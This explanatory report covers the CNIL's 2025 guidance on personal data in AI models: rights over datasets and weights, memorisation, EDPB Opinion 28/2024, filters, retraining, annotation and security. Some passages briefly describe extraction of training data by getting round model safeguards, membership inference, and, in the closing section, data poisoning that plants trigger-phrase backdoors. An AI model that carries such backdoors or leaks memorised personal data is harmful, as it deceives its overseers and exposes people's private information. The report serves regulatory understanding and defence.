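# The CNIL's guidance on personal data in AI models: individual rights, annotation, security and memorised data

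## The legal and technical background up to December 2024

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority. Since 2024 it has published recommendations on how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, applies to building AI systems. One from February 2025 covers people's rights over training data and the models trained on it. Three more from July 2025 cover annotating data (attaching the descriptions a model will learn from), securing development, and determining whether a finished model contains personal data.

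Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, the data subject, even if the information is inaccurate or public. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for that processing. These definitions work well for a file, where the controller can look up a person's entry and correct or delete it. A trained model has no such entries, but it may still reproduce someone's phone number exactly, even though nobody can point to where the number is stored. The hard question behind the CNIL's guidance on models is what a right to correct or delete data can achieve in that situation.

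### The CNIL and its how-to sheets

In the 1970s the French government planned to give every citizen a number and link all its records through it. The plan, called SAFARI, caused so much alarm that an Act of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL as an independent authority, according to the CNIL's page on its missions (2026). Today the CNIL advises government and companies, handles complaints (18,123 in 2025), investigates and imposes penalties. Its restricted committee, which has a different chair from the CNIL itself, can impose fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of annual worldwide turnover, according to the CNIL's *Status & Composition* (2025).

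The CNIL does use these powers, though so far mostly on other subjects. In *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026), it reported 83 sanctions and €486.8 million in fines for 2025, and named cookies, employee monitoring and data security as the main subjects. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the record total of fines misleading because two decisions against multinational groups make up 98% of it.

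The CNIL's AI recommendations, which it calls how-to sheets (*fiches pratiques*), have less legal force than a fine. The CNIL adopted the first batch as a formal recommendation in its *Délibération n° 2024-011 du 18 janvier 2024* (2024), and companies asked what that meant. *Public consultation* (2024), the CNIL's summary of the comments it received, explains the sheets' status. Where a sheet says "the controller must", it restates an obligation that already exists in the regulation. Where a sheet recommends a way of meeting an obligation, a controller may choose another without breaking any rule, but it must take responsibility for that choice and be able to justify it, and it may have to defend it before the CNIL. Passages labelled "good practice" go beyond what the law requires.

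The CNIL began this work with an action plan of 16 May 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. In that plan, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the CNIL listed the rights of access, rectification and objection among the topics it would address. It also reported that it had received several complaints against OpenAI and opened an inquiry. The CNIL published its first guidance sheets on 8 April 2024, after a consultation that drew 43 contributions. These sheets covered topics such as defining a purpose and choosing a legal basis, and left individual rights for later.

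A second consultation ran from 10 June to 1 October 2024. The CNIL's opening notice, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), lists a questionnaire on whether the GDPR applies to AI models themselves and seven draft sheets, including those on rights, annotation and security. In its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), the CNIL counted 62 contributions: 28 from private companies, 11 from professional bodies, 4 from law and consulting firms, 3 from civil society associations, and the rest from researchers, a think tank, individuals and public administrations. The objections that the CNIL's summaries attribute to "many contributions" therefore come from a pool in which private companies and professional bodies were the majority.

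In its February 2024 reply to the first consultation, the CNIL wrote that distributing or even storing a fine-tuned model (one that a developer has trained further on new data) counts as processing personal data if the model has memorised any. Its later questionnaire left open how to determine whether a model has memorised personal data.

### Four rights and when they apply

The relevant rights are in four articles of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

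The right of access, in Article 15, is the broadest. Anyone may ask a controller whether it holds data about them and obtain a copy, without giving a reason. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected "without undue delay". Both rights apply whatever legal ground the controller relies on.

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure only on certain grounds, such as when they have withdrawn consent, or when the controller no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal obligations.

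The right to object, in Article 21, is narrower still, because it depends on the controller's legal basis for using the data. Every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases, among them consent, contract and legal obligation. A person can object only where the controller relies on a task in the public interest or on legitimate interest, meaning a benefit to the controller or to others that the person's own interests do not override. The person must give grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop, unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds for continuing. A successful objection is also a ground for erasure, so people will often use the two rights together.

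In practice, most AI training rests on a legal basis that lets people object. A developer that scrapes the web has no contact with the people on the pages, so it cannot ask for their consent. In *AI system development* (2026), a synthesis of its recommendations, the CNIL therefore expects private developers in that position to consider legitimate interest as their legal basis, and public bodies to check whether the work belongs to a public task that the law gives them. If a developer relied on consent, people could withdraw it instead of objecting, but they could do neither if it relied on a contract or a legal obligation.

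Under Chapter III of the regulation, as published by Luxembourg's data protection authority (the CNPD), a controller may refuse a request, but within one month it must give the person its reasons and explain how to lodge a complaint or go to court.

These rights apply only to personal data. It is usually clear whether a training dataset contains personal data, but less clear whether a model does. This uncertainty matters because, in *Regulations on the protection of personal data*, part of its introductory sheet, the CNIL applies the GDPR to a European organisation's use of a model trained abroad only where the model contains personal data.

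### From a dataset to weights

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which start at more or less random values. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text from the dataset, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and calculates which small change to each weight would have made that word more likely. It then makes those changes and moves on to the next batch of text.

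In the simplest version of the procedure, step *t* replaces the weights *w*ₜ with

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η*g*ₜ

where *g*ₜ (the gradient) measures how the prediction error on that batch changes with each weight, and η is a small step size. After *T* steps the model's weights are *w*₀ − η(*g*₀ + *g*₁ + … + *g*ₜ₋₁ + …), with the sum running up to step *T* − 1. A web page about one person enters a few terms of that sum. Each of those terms shifts a great many weights very slightly, and each weight accumulates shifts from an enormous number of other pages. Nor can anyone simply subtract the page's terms afterwards, because the program computed every later gradient at weights that the page had already moved. That is the sense in which a person's contribution is both in the model and nowhere in particular.

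Most of what a model retains from this process is general, such as grammar or the fact that French phone numbers have ten digits, but it sometimes retains a specific sequence as well. Memorisation is the retention of particular training data in a form that someone can recover from the model, and regurgitation is the output of such data in response to a query. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a paper on privacy harms, reviews the conditions that favour memorisation and regurgitation. Larger models memorise more, longer prompts bring out more of what was memorised, and both duplicated and rare sequences are at risk. Duplicated and rare sequences are plausibly at risk for different reasons. Each repetition of a duplicated sequence pushes the weights in the same direction, whereas a rare string such as a phone number follows no general pattern, so the model can only predict it well by retaining it.

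Researchers have demonstrated this effect in practice. Early experimenters got GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to reproduce personal contact details from its training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that they extracted hundreds of training sequences verbatim by sending queries alone, without access to the model's weights. Later researchers also extracted training data from commercial models in service by getting round the safeguards meant to prevent it.

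Proving that a model has memorised a particular text is difficult because reproducing the text is not enough. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT repeating a passage that was not in its training data because the user pasted it in and asked for it back. The paper argues that testers should also measure how readily the model produces comparable texts that were not in the training data. If it produces those about as readily, the output is not evidence of memorisation. The same problem arises when a person finds their work email address in a chatbot's answer, since the model could have guessed it from the employer's usual format.

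To see where personal data can be, suppose a company scrapes a local newspaper's website, and one article gives the mobile number of a physiotherapist called Claire Morel.

- In the training dataset the number is a string in a file. A search finds it and an edit removes it.
- The model is the set of weights that results from training. No search will find the number there, yet the model may complete "Claire Morel can be reached on" correctly. Editing the file after training changes nothing in it.
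- The system is the chat assistant that the company builds around the model. It may have a filter that blocks phone numbers, in which case users never see Morel's although the weights still yield it. It may also have a web search that fetches the number from the newspaper's live page, and then the number appears although the model never memorised it.

### Opinion 28/2024

On 4 September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's data protection authorities sit together, whether a model in Morel's situation contains personal data. It noted that the authorities had no common position. The EDPB adopted its answer, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), on 17 December. The opinion is addressed to the national authorities, which are to take "utmost account" of it when they investigate, and it covers only models trained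 on personal data.

Ireland had asked whether the finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB replied that it does not always do so, and that authorities must decide case by case. However, it said that a model designed to give out information about people in its training data is never anonymous. Its examples are a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it, and a model built to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training.

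Most general-purpose chatbots are not designed to provide personal data about people in their training data. For such models, the EDPB's reasoning starts from the weights. It wrote that information from the dataset may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form unlike the original. Personal data encoded this way is still covered by data protection law if someone can extract it. The EDPB also accepted that a model's output may be personal data even if it is inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. This fits awkwardly with research on memorisation, which tries to distinguish recall from good guesses.

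A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

1. that someone extracts, directly from the model, personal data about people whose data went into its training;
2. that someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

The test covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The likelihood of extraction has to be insignificant for every data subject, so a low average across the dataset is not enough if a few people with unusual records remain exposed. Authorities should consider direct access to the model as well as queries. An output filter may help prevent extraction through queries, but the EDPB recognised that it may do nothing about direct access. If a filter blocks Morel's number, the number is still in the weights, and anyone who steals the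 model or downloads an open one can query it without the filter.

A model that only employees can access may need less testing than one released publicly. The controller must document which sources it left out, how it reduced the personal data, whether it used privacy-preserving training methods, and how well the model resisted known attacks. These attacks include membership inference, which estimates whether a given record was in the training dataset. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks tested. If the authority finds the documentation unconvincing, it may conclude that the controller has breached its duty of accountability under Article 5(2). The EDPB prescribed no test procedure or numerical threshold. The CNIL tried to fill that gap in July 2025 with its own method.

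Ireland also asked what happens if the developer had no right to use the data in the first place. Authorities can fine it, suspend the processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that is impossible, and if the measure is proportionate, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. What the breach means for later use depends on whether personal data remains in the model:

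- If it does and the developer deploys the model itself, the authority judges the effect case by case. A developer relying on legitimate interest must count the earlier illegality in the balance.
- If it does and another company deploys the model, that company should have made an appropriate check of how the model came about. It cannot plead ignorance where, say, a court or an authority has already found an infringement.
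- If the developer has made the model anonymous before deployment, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it. Authorities can still act against the training, and a bare assertion of anonymity does not count.

The last of these gives developers a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. If the claim holds, any illegality in a model's training does not carry over to its later operation, and people no longer have rights over the weights, because the weights contain no personal data.

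The EDPB offered individuals less. It recalled that the right to object applies wherever a controller relies on legitimate interest, and that people can ask for the deletion of data processed unlawfully. It suggested that, as an extra safeguard, controllers could let people report that a model has memorised or regurgitated their data and explain how to reproduce the output. The controller could then try machine unlearning, a set of techniques meant to remove the influence of chosen data without retraining the model from the start. But the EDPB set out no procedure for access to a model's weights or for correcting what they produce. The CNIL had attempted one in its draft sheet on rights, which it was still revising when the opinion came out.

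## Access, objection and erasure: the recommendations of February 2025

The CNIL's draft sheet on rights, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), dates from July 2024. The CNIL adopted a revised version in February 2025, and the English text, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), is dated 5 January 2026. In the revision, the CNIL dropped a duty to record the web addresses of scraped pages, softened a proposal for a list of objectors, and accepted output filters as a substitute for retraining a model.

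Both versions separate requests about the training dataset from requests about the model. The CNIL treats a training dataset much like any other large dataset, but it wants "realistic and proportionate solutions" for models. Since a correction to the dataset may never reach an existing model, the CNIL adopted a contributor's suggestion and now recommends that developers tell people whether they interpreted a request as being about the dataset or the model, and what they did about it.

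### Finding someone in a scraped dataset

Suppose Claire Morel, the physiotherapist in the scraped newspaper article, asks the company for a copy of her data. The company has never needed to know who she is. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller in that position need not keep or collect extra information just to answer such requests. If it can show that it cannot identify her, it may tell her so. For example, the CNIL says that a developer using photographs with blurred faces need not keep the unblurred originals in case someone asks for theirs.

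But Morel can supply the missing information herself, such as a username, a photograph or the address of the newspaper article. The CNIL recommends that developers explain in advance what information would help, especially where several people share a name. The company may demand proof that the data are hers only if it has reasonable doubts, and it may use the information she sends only to handle her request.

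The article's address is most useful if the company recorded which pages it scraped. In the draft, the CNIL wrote that scrapers "must retain" the domain names and the full addresses (URLs). The Centre for Information Policy Leadership objected in *How-to sheets on the development of artificial intelligence systems (second series)* that this would amount to "cataloguing the internet". The think tank also argued that keeping millions of addresses to identify people contradicts Article 11 and the principle of collecting no more data than necessary. Other contributors wanted the addresses disclosed because people generally don't learn that a developer has used their data.

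The CNIL mostly sided with the developers. It wrote in the adopted sheet that the GDPR does not require them to record every URL. A developer must still document its sources in general and provide any information it has about them. The CNIL kept a URL index, such as that of the public web archive Common Crawl, only as an example of how a developer could find people.

This makes access depend heavily on the developer's record-keeping. A company with an index can quickly find Morel's article, while one without an index may truthfully answer that it cannot find her, and then owes her little more than a general description of its sources. The CNIL told contributors that developers must anticipate technical difficulties from the design stage, and that the difficulty of retraining a model does not excuse failing to act on a dataset. But it set no minimum for how searchable a dataset must be.

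The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes one such request. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used to train any model. They later complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to the Commission, the Irish authority that handles complaints against OpenAI's Irish company. OpenAI said it has no index of its training data by person. It could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but would miss other mentions of the person. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. When the complainant also objected to training, OpenAI agreed to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs.

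The complainant did not answer the regulator's last enquiry, and the regulator closed the case as amicably resolved in May 2025, nearly two years after the original request. It never ruled on whether the search was good enough. Such a search would find Morel's phone number, but it could miss an article that discussed her without giving the number.

### Copies, corrections and objections

If the company finds the article, Morel can obtain the passage about her. The Court of Justice of the EU held in case C-487/21 that the right of access includes extracts where a person needs them to exercise other rights effectively. The CNIL recommends including any annotations and metadata in a form she can understand. The company must respect the rights of other people in the article, as well as trade secrets and intellectual property.

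She can then ask the company to correct her data, which may include wrong labels, or object and ask for deletion. Under Article 19, the company must tell everyone who received the dataset about a correction or deletion, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This is easier if the company knows who has copies, so the CNIL recommends distributing data through a programming interface where possible, particularly in the riskiest cases, or at least logging downloads. It also suggests a licence clause that requires re-users to act on later objections and deletions.

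An objection is most effective before training. In its draft, the CNIL suggested as good practice a "black list" where people could register their details with a developer, which would then avoid collecting their data from certain sites. According to the CNIL, several contributors replied that the GDPR does not require such a list and that it would be hard to operate. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership added that a developer would have to identify people in data where it otherwise never would have. Two academics criticised the list because they thought it would legitimise scraping and leave people to protect themselves.

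In the adopted text, the CNIL merely "encourages" technical solutions that let people object before collection. It compares them to opt-outs in intellectual property and mentions lists as one option. This addresses the companies' criticism but not the academics'. People still have to take the initiative, and developers have less specific advice about what to offer them.

The CNIL has since published a practical, service-by-service guide to objecting. According to UNIL's *Artificial Intelligence and privacy*, it explains which ChatGPT setting to switch off and how to complete Meta's forms, which people without an account can also use. The guide does not assess whether these services comply with the GDPR.

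Developers also wanted to know when they could refuse an objection. They proposed compelling grounds including the freedom to conduct a business, improving the service and keeping the data representative. Criteo (2024), a French advertising company with its own AI laboratory, warned that deletions could bias a model or make its results inaccurate. One non-governmental organisation answered that refusals should remain exceptional. The CNIL gave examples of when a request about a model would be disproportionate, but did not address each proposed ground individually.

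### Finding someone in the model

People have rights over a model only if it is not anonymous under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024. The CNIL considers that large language models generally contain personal data, since they can provide information about people, especially public figures. It accepts that a developer usually cannot find everything a model has memorised about one person unless that person helps.

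In some cases, however, the developer can locate a person's data and act on it. Some simpler models, such as support vector machines, keep certain training examples explicitly in their parameters. Other AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up answers in a separate knowledge base.

For a language model, the CNIL recommends a procedure for querying the model with carefully chosen prompts. The developer may ask the person for prompts they believe reveal their data. If the developer still has the dataset, it can look for the person there first and then test whether the model reproduces the data it found. In Morel's case, the developer would enter the words that come before her number in the article and check whether the model responds with the number.

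The CNIL warns that the result may be a statistical guess rather than memorised data, or may come from another part of the system. If it comes from a knowledge base that another company added, Morel must ask that company to remove her number.

What the developer should tell her depends on the outcome:

- If it has verified that the model memorised her data, it must confirm this. If she asked for a copy, it should give her the results of its investigation, with examples of outputs that contain her data.
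- If it can neither show memorisation nor exclude it, the CNIL recommends telling her that it is "not impossible" that the model memorised her data.
- If it still has the training data, it should also confirm that it used her data for training and that the model may have retained it.

Many people will probably get the "not impossible" answer, because failed prompts do not prove that no prompt would work. The answer is honest but gives Morel little to act on. She is more likely to get a useful answer from a developer that kept a searchable dataset, because the text of the article makes a good prompt. A developer that deleted its dataset can only guess what the model might have retained, based on the general type of data.

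### Retraining, filters and unlearning

Suppose the model does complete Morel's number and she asks for it to be erased. In the draft, the CNIL named one remedy for models: correcting the dataset and retraining. It wanted developers to consider this unless it would be disproportionate.

The contributors disagreed widely about retraining. Criteo called it unreasonable to demand retraining unless the person faces a high risk, at least until a cheap and robust unlearning technique exists. It added that the original data may no longer be available and that the new model might perform worse. Others told the CNIL that retraining for each request was too much but that periodic retraining, for example every six months, would be reasonable. One company pointed out that developers regularly update most commercial models anyway, unlike open-source ones. One contributor, however, argued that the GDPR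 gives developers no explicit basis for avoiding retraining because it would be disproportionate.

In the adopted sheet, the CNIL kept retraining as the preferred remedy and added output filters for cases where retraining is disproportionate, whether temporarily or permanently. Most contributors favoured filters, but two professional associations worried about bias and performance, and a third doubted that filters work well enough. In response, the CNIL required developers to demonstrate that their filters are effective and that users cannot get round them.

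Filters are also useful between retraining runs. A developer must normally answer a request within one month, which it can extend by two months if requests are complex or numerous. The CNIL lets it collect requests and deal with them in a single retraining run. But if it retrains every six months, someone who writes just after a run will wait almost six months, when the maximum is three, so the CNIL suggests using a filter in the meantime. After retraining, the developer must provide the new version to its users, if necessary with a contract that requires them to keep up to date. It is hard to see how this could work for models that anyone can download. The CNIL suggests encouraging recipients to delete old versions, but they can refuse.

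The CNIL prefers that filters apply general rules rather than check a list of objectors. A general rule might replace any private phone number in an output with a placeholder. A list of objectors is itself a file of personal data that someone could steal, and the filter's behaviour can reveal who is on it. If a chatbot gives the mobile number of every physiotherapist in town except Morel, an observer may infer that she objected and that her data was probably in the training dataset. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership pointed out that if one Antoine Martin objects, a filter that blocks his name may suppress information about every Antoine Martin.

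General rules avoid these problems because they treat everybody alike, but they suit some data better than others. A chatbot can mask all private phone numbers and remain useful, but it couldn't answer questions about politics if it masked all names. To stop false statements about a named person, a developer may therefore need a list. The CNIL allows one as a fallback if the developer secures it and assesses how much it makes membership inference easier.

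The CNIL calls retraining the most effective technique because it can erase or correct data "at the heart of the model". It offers no experiments in support, but for retraining from the start the reason follows from how training works. Write *A*(*D*) for the model that a training procedure *A* produces from a dataset *D*, and *x* for Morel's article. Retraining produces

*A*(*D* ∖ *x*)

which is a model trained on everything except the article. No gradient from *x* ever enters the calculation, so the new weights cannot have memorised her number from that page. Two conditions apply:

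- The run must start from fresh weights. If the developer merely continues training the old model on the cleaned dataset, it starts from weights that the article has already shifted.
- The developer must remove every copy. If another site reprinted the number, the new model can memorise it from there, so successful erasure from the model still depends on a good search of the dataset.

Machine unlearning tries to turn the existing model *A*(*D*) into something close to *A*(*D* ∖ *x*) with much less computation than retraining. Success is hard to verify, because a modified model may stop giving Morel's number in response to the obvious prompts while its weights still hold enough information to recover it. In that case the developer has suppressed the data without removing it. To show convincingly that the data has been removed, the developer would have to try to recover the number, for instance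 with differently worded prompts or further training.

Several contributors asked for a way to measure how completely an unlearning method deletes data. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership wanted the CNIL to say what level of deletion would satisfy an erasure request. The CNIL described research on unlearning as promising but did not set a level. Retraining from the start therefore has a clear advantage in principle, because a developer who uses a cheaper method has no set standard to meet.

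### When a developer may refuse

To decide whether a remedy is proportionate, the CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk that disclosure poses to the person against the burden on the developer. In assessing that burden, it considers whether the remedy is technically feasible, how much computing, labour and money it requires, and its environmental impact.

In one example, a large language model draws on many public sources and correctly informs users about the roles of certain public figures. One of these figures asks for erasure. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive.

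In the other case, a developer trained a model on real claims to help insurance companies. The developer did not make the model anonymous because that would have harmed its performance. A claimant discovers that certain questions lead the model to reveal details of the financial settlement of their claim. The developer must in principle respond to the claimant's request by proposing solutions, even though the claimant had not previously objected to being in the training data. The CNIL does not say that the solution has to be retraining.

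Many requests will fall between these two cases. Morel's number appeared in a newspaper, so it is not confidential in the way an insurance settlement is, but she is not a public figure either. Retraining a large model for her alone would probably be disproportionate. Masking phone numbers is far easier, so an outright refusal would be hard to defend. Under the CNIL's approach, the company would most likely delete the article from its dataset, filter phone numbers now and leave the article out of the next full training run.

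The test has a firmer legal basis for some rights than for others. The right to object already involves balancing, and the CNIL treats erasure from a model as largely a consequence of objecting. But unlawful processing is a separate ground for erasure, and Article 16 on rectification contains no exception for cost. The contributor who disputed any exemption for disproportionate retraining has the strongest case in these two situations. The CNIL responded by spelling out its criteria but cited no provision extending the balancing to such requests.

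In *AI and GDPR* (2025), which announced the recommendations, the CNIL said in broad terms that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulties may sometimes justify refusing a request. In the sheet itself, it warned that developers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse, if research on unlearning and re-identification advances.

### Complaints about chatbot output

When the CNIL explains the proportionality test, it lists a false accusation of a crime as one of the harms. Such a case has been before regulators since March 2025. When a Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a story in which he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires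 personal data to be accurate. noyb says it asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results.

The Irish authority has since taken the lead. The case was still pending in late November 2026, twenty months after noyb filed it, and the last entry in noyb's public log dates from June 2025. Dawn (2025) reported that by the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web and no longer identified Holmen as a murderer, though noyb maintained that the false information remained in the system. A web search can correct what users see without changing the model's weights, so the improved answer does not show whether noyb is right.

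People also disagree about whether such a story is personal data. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks (October 2026), argues that this depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. Holmen's case looks strong even on that test, because the story combined his full name with elements that resembled his real life. The CNIL's draft sheet stated that outputs about an identifiable person may be personal data regardless of accuracy. The CNIL removed the passage after contributors disagreed about it, and promised to return to the subject elsewhere.

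An earlier noyb complaint against OpenAI, filed in Austria in 2024, concerns both inaccurate output and the impossibility of obtaining access to the data (noyb, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*). It too went to Ireland, where it was still pending in late 2025. Quebec's privacy regulator, the CAI (2026), found that OpenAI had not fully met its obligations under Quebec's private-sector privacy law, after an investigation that covered the accuracy of outputs as well as access and correction.

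The CNIL does not appear to have published a ruling on a rights request against a model developer. It does penalise other companies over these rights. The CNIL's *Failure to respect the rights of individuals* reports a €300,000 fine against Extia, a firm that recruits consultants. Jurisdiction partly explains the difference. The authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border complaints, so Ireland's authority would normally handle a French user's complaint about ChatGPT. Limited staffing may also be a reason. In the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), its president said its AI department had six staff, in a year when the CNIL received 20,150 complaints on all subjects.

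## Annotation and security: the recommendations of July 2025

Developers usually receive requests to correct or erase data after collecting it, and often after training a model. Two of the sheets that the CNIL (2025) published on 22 July 2025 cover the earlier work of labelling the data and keeping it secure during development.

### When a label is personal data

The CNIL's *Annotating data* (2024) includes the example of a nursing home that wants its cameras to detect falls. Annotators look at images of residents and label each person "standing" or "lying down". These labels serve as the correct answers during training, and the model learns to predict them for new images.

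Some contributors to the 2024 consultation objected that labels often contain no personal data. The CNIL replied that a label can be personal data because it contains a name or an identifier, or because it describes something that is itself personal data. For example, the word "lying" attached to an image of a recognisable resident in a corridor at night records that she was on the floor, even though the word alone reveals nothing about anyone. The GDPR covers both the label and the image as long as someone can link them.

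Labels can also make people easier to identify. One contributor noted that an identifier or a timestamp can link several items about the same person, and the CNIL agreed that this matters when a developer tries to anonymise its data. The same link would also make it easier for a resident to exercise her rights, because the developer could use it to find all of her images if she asked for a copy.

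### Which labels a developer may choose

The principle of minimisation restricts labels to what the training needs. The CNIL accepts a label as relevant if theory or experiment links it to the model's performance, or if such a link is plausible enough. Some indirectly useful labels are therefore allowed. For example, a developer training a model to recognise traffic signs may also label billboards, because that should reduce false alarms, and may record the weather or the time of day to check whether the model does worse in some conditions.

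A developer that buys or downloads a labelled dataset must remove the labels it does not need. Companies that sell ready-made datasets should make this possible, for example by offering separate categories of labels. The CNIL treats a company that builds a dataset to a customer's specification as a processor, meaning an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's behalf.

Accuracy is harder to achieve because a label is usually only a word or two and cannot fully describe a person. A model may also later repeat the label's mistakes about other people. The CNIL therefore wants labels to use objective criteria and avoid degrading terms and value judgements. Contributors replied that annotators sometimes have to use their judgement even when the criteria are objective. The CNIL conceded that objectivity is a goal in such cases and not a strict requirement. It also accepted that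 a label may damage someone's reputation and still be accurate and justified, for instance in fighting crime.

### Checking the annotators' work

The CNIL recommends a written procedure that assigns each task to named roles, so that only authorised people see the data. Annotators should be able to report labels that do not fit. Before the main work starts, the developer should run a trial phase to test the labels and the procedure, examine a random sample closely and, if several people annotate, measure how far they agree.

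The CNIL does not prescribe a measure of agreement. A common one is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose two annotators each label the same 100 nursing-home images:

| | Second: lying | Second: standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: lying | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First: standing | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

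They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 images, so observed agreement is *p*ₒ = 0.85. But the first annotator chooses "lying" for 30% of the images and the second for 25%. If they assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree with probability

*p*ₑ = (0.30 × 0.25) + (0.70 × 0.75) = 0.60

Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they actually achieve:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

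The raw agreement rate of 85% is misleadingly high because most of the images are easy. The two annotators agreed on only 20 of the 35 images that at least one of them labelled "lying", which is worrying for a system meant to detect falls. The developer might find that the instructions don't say how to label someone sitting on the floor. Even a high kappa would not prove the labels right, since two annotators can make the same mistake.

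Once the main annotation work begins, the CNIL wants the developer to log changes to the labels and keep checking their quality. It suggests random samples, audits and discussions between annotators, developers and, if they are known, the system's users. The developer should also review a dataset before putting it to a new use. Images labelled for recognising vehicles, for example, may not be good enough for detecting pedestrians.

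As good practice, the CNIL also suggests having an ethics adviser or committee help choose the labels and check that annotators follow the procedure. Contributors complained that both the adviser and the procedure were burdensome. The CNIL answered that developers already use such procedures to get good labels and can reuse them for later projects. It defended the adviser as a protection against discriminatory labels but said involving one would not always be relevant.

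Other contributors wanted to limit the recommendations to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The CNIL refused, because the AI Act and the GDPR assess risk differently. A model trained on sensitive data about vulnerable people may pose a high risk under the GDPR even if its developer never puts it on the market and the AI Act does not apply.

### What people can do about their labels

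A nursing-home resident's rights of access, correction, erasure and objection cover the labels on her images, so a developer that deletes an image at her request must also delete the image's labels.

The right to portability is narrower than the right of access. It lets people receive the data they have provided, in a reusable format, and take it to another service, but only where the controller relies on consent or a contract. The CNIL gives the example of voice-assistant users who agree to share recordings so that the company can improve its language model. The company's staff add labels that analyse what the users said. Portability doesn't cover these labels because the users did not provide them, though users can still see them through an access request.

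People can use these rights only if they know that someone has labelled their data, so the information a developer gives them must mention annotation. As good practice, the CNIL suggests also explaining the purpose of the annotation, who does it and what guarantees the annotators have on pay, working conditions and psychological support. Several contributors found this excessive. The CNIL kept the recommendation on working conditions, arguing that these details may help people assess the risks and decide whether to exercise their rights. However, it allowed developers to leave them out where other information is more useful.

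In rare cases, the developer should tell people which label it assigned. The CNIL's example is a tool that analyses a household's gas consumption. Its analysis may improve if users can confirm that it has correctly identified their boiler or oven.

The CNIL thinks that labelling someone is rarely profiling. Under the GDPR, profiling means automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour, whereas most annotation only classifies data so that a model can learn from it. Annotation also doesn't usually count as an automated decision under Article 22, because a training label has no legal or similarly significant effect on the person at that stage, though the finished system's outputs often do. This reasoning is convincing for labels such as "standing" and "lying", but it would be weaker for software that automatically labelled job applicants "reliable" or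 "unreliable".

### Labels that reveal sensitive data

A label may reveal someone's health, ethnic origin or political opinions even if the original data did not. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, as it does for some health research. The CNIL recommends using synthetic data instead wherever possible.

If a developer has a valid exception, the CNIL recommends using factual criteria. For example, the developer can measure the colour of a person's skin in a photograph as an RGB value (the amounts of red, green and blue) instead of having an annotator judge their ethnic origin. The developer still needs the exception, since the CNIL recommends this method for processing that is already lawful. The RGB value also varies with the lighting and the camera, and a model may still use it as a proxy for ethnic origin.

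The CNIL also recommends more frequent checks on sensitive labels, stricter access controls and, where possible, annotation by the developer's own staff. It wants developers to study whether a model trained on the labels might reveal them. An organisation that only supplies the dataset objected that it cannot assess a model somebody else trains. The CNIL agreed, but recommended as good practice that suppliers pass on what they know about duplicates and unusual records. Models tend to memorise both, so this information could help a developer decide where to look for memorised data before anyone complains.

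### Where attacks are likely to come from

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The CNIL's *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2024) sets three objectives for developers: to keep the data confidential, to protect the performance and integrity of the AI system, and to secure the wider information system around it, including backups and interfaces.

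The CNIL then lists four factors that affect the risk:

- the nature of the data, since leaked bank details do more harm than a leaked postcode;
- how well the developer controls the data, models and tools it takes from others;
- how people can access the system and how much its outputs reveal;
- the context of use, since a medical diagnosis tool needs more protection than one for trying on dresses virtually.

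The CNIL recommends giving users information such as a confidence score so that they can spot errors, but warns that this score can make membership inference easier.

Even so, the CNIL considers attacks on models less likely than attacks on ordinary components. An attacker who wants Claire Morel's phone number, for example, may find it easier to exploit a software flaw and copy the training dataset than to extract the number from the model's weights.

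### Poisoned data

An attacker can also change what a model learns by adding malicious examples to its training data, which is called data poisoning. One common aim is to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model otherwise behaves normally.

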